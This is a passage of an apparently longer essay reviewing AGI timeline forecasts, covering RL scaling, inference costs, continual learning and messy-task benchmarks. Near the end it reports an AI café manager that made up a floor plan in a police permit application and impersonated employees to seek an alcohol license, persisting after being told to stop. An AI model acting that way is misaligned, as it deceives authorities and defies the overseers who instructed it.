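Khatri and colleagues ran the most systematic public study of how reinforcement learning scales, using more than 400,000 hours of GPU time. They found that the share of problems a model solves, *R*, follows an S-shaped curve:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)^*B*).

Here *R*₀ is the score before training, *C* is the computation used so far, *A* is the ceiling, *C*ₘ is the computation at which the model has made half its total gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. If *B* is 1, a model has made 91% of its gain at ten times *C*ₘ and 99% at a hundred times. The researchers fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run, and its projection closely matched the second half.

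Their best recipe had a ceiling of 0.61, so on this curve no amount of extra training would take that model past 61% on its test problems. The ceiling applies only to a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems, so the curve is not necessarily more pessimistic than Ord's straight line. Doing the calculations in the model's last layer more precisely raised one earlier recipe's ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing longer attempts also raised the ceiling. A larger model outperformed the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning, which suggests that spending money on a better starting model also makes reinforcement learning cheaper.

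Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, notes that the best recipe in this study had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the algorithm behind R1. In Ord's calculation, doubling the slope would cut the factor of 10,000 to 100. These experiments were far smaller than o1's or o3's training, so the improvement may not fully carry over. Still, OpenAI had little reason to economize on reinforcement learning while it was a tiny part of the total cost, so its early charts probably overstate what reinforcement learning has to cost.

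### The cost of running the models

If companies can't afford more training, they can still have models reason for longer, but they pay for the extra reasoning every time someone uses the model. In Ord's example, an early reasoning model cost perhaps 1% more to train but produced chains of reasoning about 30 times as long. In January 2026, Rob Wiblin thought this trend was leading toward AI that cost more than the people it would replace.

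Anders Cairns Woodruff of Redwood Research tested that idea with METR's data. For each model, he took successful runs on tasks about as long as its time horizon and divided the cost of each run by the cost of paying a person to do the task. Runs by recent models cost about 3% of what a person would, and the ratio had not risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours. He then counted a task as done only if the model finished it within a budget. The horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months under every budget he tried, from no limit down to 1/32 of the human cost. Models were writing much longer chains of thought mainly because they were doing bigger jobs, which also take people longer.

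Ord found moderate evidence that the hourly cost of frontier models was rising exponentially. To estimate hourly cost, he took the budget per task at which a model's time horizon stopped growing and divided it by that horizon. Woodruff objects that this budget must also cover tasks much longer than the horizon. GPT-5, for example, completed one- to two-hour tasks at a median cost of $1.29, but needed a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon of that length. Woodruff estimates that the method overstates hourly costs by a factor of 9 to 64. The graph Ord used also priced o3 and GPT-5 at the rates of o1, an unusually expensive model.

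Woodruff's figure has weaknesses. It covers only successful runs, and models may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of a given length. Including failures raised the ratio for o1 and o3, but there was still no upward trend. He also had to estimate prices from total token counts. METR's tasks have checkable answers, so the 3% leaves out the time an employer would spend judging the quality of the work.

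In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin partly retracts his January argument because of this analysis. He cautions that it is one analysis of one benchmark, but he no longer expects inference costs to hold back capabilities much in the next few years. At 3% of human cost, a company could run a model about 30 times longer on an important problem before a person became cheaper. Wiblin expects this to give a one-time gain, sometimes a small one. The gain may be larger with newer models, since some now keep improving with more computation than they ever used on one task in training (Tillman, 2026, *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*).

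Prices for any given level of ability are also falling fast. Epoch AI compared two models that scored about 27% on FrontierMath. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens, and in December GPT-5.2 needed 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. Across tasks, Epoch roughly estimates that prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Benchmarks may overstate the ability of small, cheap models, which are often brittle in real use. Falling prices also don't help anyone who needs the newest ability as soon as it appears, but a delay of a year or two matters far less to a forecast of AGI than a permanent barrier would.

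Ord's forecast depends only partly on these costs. He expects growth in computation to slow, but he also doubts that benchmarks reveal how many abilities are still missing, and he thinks AGI may need new concepts. In July 2026 his median date for transformative AI was 2038. He describes transformative AI as AI able to take over the world and at least double the pace of science. His 80% interval ran from about three years to more than a hundred, and he could not rule out arrival within nine months. He argues for "broad timelines," which means preparing for both early and late arrival instead of picking a date.

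### Whether RLVR adds abilities

Another doubt is whether RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@*k*, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is correct. A model that succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt has a pass@*k* of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

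Suppose a base model, one that has only been through pre-training, solves one problem 20% of the time and another 2% of the time. RLVR raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero, so the average score on a single attempt rises from 11% to 45%. With 256 attempts, however, the base model will almost certainly solve both problems, because its chance of solving the second at least once is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 99%. The trained model will still solve only the first.

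Yue and colleagues found this pattern in math, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva math benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the single-attempt score from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. The researchers read the base model's answers to 25 grade-school problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of the problems.

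If this were true of all RLVR, pre-training would limit what reasoning models could do, and companies would have to return to scaling it up. But the researchers tested fairly small open models, one of which had trained for only 832 steps, and they left open whether much more training would change the result. Some later work suggests that it can. In ProRL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained for about 2,000 steps on a mix of tasks and found solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities, according to Khatri and colleagues. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also concludes that training with a curriculum can extend a model's reasoning beyond its base. Epoch AI says that larger-scale reinforcement learning has made some tasks possible, including many of METR's, that earlier models could not do with any amount of inference computation.

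The distinction also matters less for long tasks. If a job takes 100 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it will finish without an error about once in 38,000 tries. At 99% per step, it will do so 37% of the time. Training that improved only reliability would therefore turn a useless agent into a useful one, and Wiblin thinks something like this happened with coding agents in late 2025.

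Researchers at Apple made a related claim about finished reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They tested pairs of models, one trained to reason at length and one not, on puzzles of increasing size, such as moving a stack of disks between pegs. The ordinary models did as well or better on small puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both scored zero on the largest.

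*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, argues that the tests were at fault because models ran into limits on the length of their answers, some puzzles had no solution, and a long solution isn't necessarily a hard one. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks takes at least 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 moves, but a few lines of code can list them all. These are good objections to the claim of a fundamental limit, but they don't show that the models of mid-2025 could have carried out such a long procedure reliably. That question matters much less now that models complete software tasks that take people a full day or more.

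### What the mathematical proofs add

In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model was a general language model and used no mathematical software. By Wiblin's account, it listed the possible ways to disprove the conjecture and worked through them until one succeeded. The necessary ideas were already in the literature, but one came from a distant branch of mathematics. Most experts had believed the conjecture, and one mathematician had given up on a similar approach because it was so laborious.

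Wiblin did not change his forecast in response, because he already expected AI to become superhuman at math and OpenAI had not said how much computation it had spent on other problems the model failed to solve. He made that judgment in July, and AI has since settled more famous problems. It is no longer reasonable to argue that reasoning models can only repeat solutions people have already found.

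The proofs do not settle the pass@*k* dispute, however, because nobody has reported giving the base models the same problems with as many attempts. They are also little evidence of what ordinary work would cost. A company needs to find a proof only once and can check it, so a method that fails thousands of times may still be worth paying for. An employer who receives a thousand business plans from a model has no comparable way to pick out the good one.

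## The case for longer forecasts from missing abilities

Cheap reasoning would do little to bring AGI closer if most jobs depend on an ability that reasoning models lack. Skeptics often point to continual learning, the ability to improve from experience on the job and retain the gains, as a new employee does over months. They also doubt that training on checkable problems helps much with tasks that have unclear goals, many possible choices and slow or ambiguous feedback.

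### Patel's dilemma

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came to this view by using the models. By June 2025 he had probably spent over a hundred hours building tools to clean up transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays, but the results, which he rated five out of ten, did not improve. A model could pick up his taste after he rewrote a few paragraphs, but it lost this when the session ended, while his human editors kept getting better. Patel (2025) compares this to a saxophone class in which each student makes one attempt, leaves, and is replaced by a beginner who has only written notes on what went wrong and could not play well on the first try, however good the notes were.

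He gave even odds that AI could do his small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and even odds that by 2032 it could learn on the job as well as a person in any white-collar work.

In December 2025, AI companies were buying large numbers of RL environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks and a way to score them. The blogger invertedpassion (2026), in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, describes an environment for cross-border leveraged buyouts, in which an investor buys a foreign company mostly with borrowed money. An expert in such deals supplies the documents and spreadsheets and writes the criteria for success. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues that all this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, AGI is not imminent. He also quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compared the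 practice to building the old expert systems, for which specialists' knowledge had to be written into software piece by piece.

Patel accepts that, for common tools such as web browsers, it's more efficient to teach a skill once and share it with every copy of a model. But he thinks most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one company, or even one week. He gives the example of a biologist who has to judge whether a dot on a slide is really a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her a model could easily be trained to do this, but her lab prepares slides in its own way, and she has many other small tasks like this one.

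The spending is weaker evidence than Patel suggests, because a company that expects AGI in 2029 would still buy the environments to earn the revenue it needs in 2027.

Ryan Greenblatt disputed the idea that reinforcement learning differs in kind from human learning, since people also notice when something goes well or badly and adjust. He thought models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but that both weaknesses are matters of degree and are shrinking. Mowshowitz thought simple workarounds would fix much of what annoyed Patel. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he suggested giving the model a collection of past edits, or leaving comments in code to explain why an optimization must stay. This seems right for preferences that someone can write down, but less convincing for a skill like playing the saxophone.

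### Automating AI research first

The dilemma leaves out the possibility that a model that cannot learn on the job might still be good enough at AI research to help invent one that can. In December 2025, Patel called this "super implausible" because people had been looking for such an algorithm for most of a century and the model would lack learning abilities that children have. Daniel Kokotajlo had already said that this was his only serious disagreement with Patel. He gave even odds that humanlike learning would arrive by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel's even-odds date, because he expected automated coding to speed up the necessary research.

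In August 2026, Patel still argued in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that AI could not do whole jobs by writing itself notes between sessions. Three months later, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away.

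Patel changed his mind after AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a million-dollar reward, in 88 hours. Toby Ord had pointed out that there was very little evidence that AI could ask powerful new questions in mathematics. Patel replied that AI had solved the problem without that ability, and that AI research needs the ability even less. Mathematicians mostly want to understand why something is true, whereas an AI company mainly wants a training method that works and can test one by experiment.

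Patel still thinks the models learn badly, but he no longer bases a long AGI forecast on this. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor.

Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, replied that someone has to define a measure for AI to improve that the AI can't game, and that defining it is most of the work. Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He added that learning algorithms tend to be general. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation.

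His first measure is fast and inexpensive, which helps explain why pre-training improved so steadily. Learning on the job is harder to measure, because directly testing whether a model improves over six months of work takes six months. Shorter tests may be good substitutes, but someone has to show that they are. METR has also found that agents trail experts in judgment when feedback is slow. Patel's dilemma therefore doesn't prove that AGI is distant, but getting around it depends on finding ways to study learning in short experiments.

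### Erdil and Besiroglu on the rest of the economy

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put less weight on any single missing ability. In April 2025, as they were starting Mechanize, they told Patel's podcast that AI was decades from automating most work. They argued that people tend to overrate math and programming because they find them hard, while much of a job is things people find easy, such as keeping a long project on track or noticing that something is wrong. They compared talk of an intelligence explosion to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion," when it depended on decades of change in farming, transport, law and finance as well as engines. Erdil guessed that AI able to stand in for any remote worker would arrive around 2045.

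Mechanize's business followed from a related view about data. In an essay Patel quotes, the company wrote that freely available internet text was enough for language but not for reliable agents. It compared this to training GPT-4 on all the text that existed in 1980, which would have been far too little even with enough computing power. RL environments are meant to supply the missing data. If each kind of work needs its own environments, automation should spread gradually, starting with the work that is easiest to simulate and most profitable.

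That process may be speeding up. invertedpassion estimates the industry that produces such data at $10 billion and says AI agents now help build the environments. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) reports that Google proposed paying $1.5 billion for Mechanize's technology and staff in August 2026. IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) reports that Google completed the hiring deal in September to strengthen its AI coding. At least one leading company evidently still puts a high value on training in particular skills.

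Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, has a median of 2040 for full automation, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). That is somewhat earlier than his 2045 guess for remote work, even though full automation sounds at least as demanding. Despite his 2040 median, he gives a 10% to 20% chance that, within three years, AI will improve its own software fast enough to make something like ten years of progress in six months, without needing more chips or much new real-world data. Kokotajlo, who was debating him, puts the chance above 50%. Both agreed that the difference was not huge and that either figure called for a serious plan.

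### Karpathy's reversal

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that "the year of agents" would really be a decade. Willison (2025) notes that Karpathy used "agent" to mean something close to an employee or intern. Karpathy thought current agents lacked several things such a worker needs, including continual learning.

Karpathy also had a low opinion of reinforcement learning, which he described as "sucking supervision through a straw." One of his complaints was that it reinforces every step of a successful attempt, including the wrong turns, as GRPO does. He expected even AGI to blend into ordinary economic growth of about 2% a year. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that this position is indefensible because it ignores much of what AGI could do.

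Two months later Karpathy tried the new coding agents and wrote, "I've never felt this much behind as a programmer." The agents had simply become more reliable, and as far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had made any progress on continual learning in the meantime.

This is strong evidence that an agent can be very useful without continual learning, at least in programming. It is much weaker evidence about Karpathy's intern. Much of a software project's history is recorded in its code, comments and tests, so an agent that remembers nothing can catch up by reading them. A sales team or a hospital ward writes down much less of what its staff know. The December comment was also about programming, and it didn't include a new date for AGI. Forecasters who thought any valuable agent needed continual learning should have changed their minds, but those who thought it necessary for replacing whole employees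 had less reason to.

### Other accounts of what is missing

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, says that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says the world is too complex for any fixed model, so an agent has to keep learning from its own experience. He believes that catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old, is "totally curable," and he has co-founded a company to build agents that keep learning. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, also wants agents to learn mainly from experience instead of human data. Yann LeCun thinks that predicting words will not give a system an adequate model of the physical world. Gary Marcus considers neural networks unreliable on unfamiliar problems, so he wants to combine them with explicit symbolic reasoning.

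François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and he designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to measure it. After o3 passed the first version, he and his colleagues released harder ones, the third of which puts the player into unfamiliar games without instructions. In 2025 Chollet shortened his estimate for AGI from about ten years to about five, because models had begun to adapt to new problems while working on them.

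Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people." Dario Amodei had said that August that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was not such an obstacle, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, agrees that models will be superhuman at the engineering behind large training runs within a few years. He expects this to make experiments much easier, but not to make the models dramatically different in nature. His disagreement with Patel is now mostly about whether a large number of easy experiments would produce a new way of learning.

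These accounts overlap, but they are not a list of known requirements for AGI. Several of them would have made a world-class AI mathematician seem further off than it was.

### Whether the training transfers

If training on math and code also makes models better at other work, companies may not need a separate fix for each missing ability. Nobody can tell from released models how much it helps, because developers train them on many things at once. Patel points out that reasoning models began with math and code and are now useful in many fields. But companies also bought training data for those fields.

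A cleaner test is to train a model on one subject and test it on others. Maggie Huan, Xiang Yue and colleagues did this in 2025 with a 14-billion-parameter model. They trained one version by reinforcement learning on math alone, and another to imitate written solutions to math problems. The first generalized well to other subjects, while the second often lost general abilities. But when the team compared more than 20 publicly available reasoning models, most that were good at math had gained little elsewhere. DeepSeek's test of its reasoning stage had also given mixed results outside math.

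Skills learned through reinforcement learning can transfer to other subjects, depending on the training method. But these experiments mostly used short tasks, and a model that gets better at science questions after studying math may be no better at running a project for three months. Wiblin considers the extent of this transfer one of the main unanswered questions in AGI forecasting. He suspects the companies know more from their own experiments, but they haven't published the results.

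### Tests on messy tasks

Wiblin reviewed five attempts to measure performance on more realistic work. The results below are from July 2026, before the models of that autumn.

| Test | What the AI does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Specific computer tasks from 44 professions | Graders prefer a human expert's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 | About $10,000, against more than $60,000 for a good human player |
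| AI Village | Carries out real projects, alone or in teams | $2,000 raised for charity; 23 people at a live event |
| Andon Labs' shop and café | Manages real businesses in San Francisco and Stockholm | Both operate, and both lose money |
| AA-Briefcase | A month of work in fields such as product management | The best model completes everything in a task about 3% of the time |

Models do best when someone else has already defined the job. In September 2025, the best models beat human experts on GDPval about 40% of the time, and they have improved substantially since. Human judges scored the original answers and AI judges scored the recent ones, which may favor the models, but AI judges also preferred the human answers a year ago. The larger limitation is that each task comes with clear instructions, while a real estate broker, for example, also has to decide which tasks are worth doing.

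The café shows what happens when nobody does this for the model. The AI manager, Mona, hired two baristas, arranged electricity and broadband, and applied to the police for permission to put seats outside, but it made up the floor plan in the application. It also impersonated an Andon Labs employee to try to get an alcohol license, and when told to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. It sometimes missed the deadline for ordering food, and it bought 120 eggs although the café had no way to cook them. After two months, the bank balance had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000.

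The San Francisco shop fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. Its manager handled daily operations fairly well but gave almost no thought to long-term strategy. The agents in the AI Village, by contrast, spent far too long planning and too little time acting.

These are real failures, but most new cafés run by people also fail, and Andon Labs had no identical café with a human manager for comparison. Wiblin describes the change over time as a move from "catastrophic failure to mere failure." His only major reason in 2026 to expect AGI later is that AI is still weak at messy work, and he says a profitable shop would change his mind considerably.

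None of this shows whether messy tasks are catching up with clean ones, because the two have no common unit. The closest thing to a usable trend comes from Vending-Bench 2, where models finished with about $1,000 in mid-2025 and about $10,000 a year later. That tenfold rise matches the recent growth in METR's time horizon, but the match means very little because dollars from a simulated vending machine and hours of programming measure different things.

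Even on this one test, the estimated time to reach human level depends on how earnings are projected. The models gained $9,000 in a year. If the human level is $60,000, they have $50,000 to go, which would take about five and a half years at that rate. If their earnings instead keep multiplying by ten each year, the remaining factor of six would take about nine months. Two data points are too few to show which projection is better. Some recent models also earned less because their developers had trained them to behave more ethically, and the best strategy involves pushing suppliers to hand over stock almost for free.

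It is even harder to measure a trend with the other tests. The AI Village has changed its projects, models and software over time, AA-Briefcase was new in July, and each of Andon Labs' businesses is a single case. A better test would give successive models and experienced people the same long assignments over several years, with the same resources and the same human judges. This would be slow and expensive for the same reason that messy work is hard to train on.
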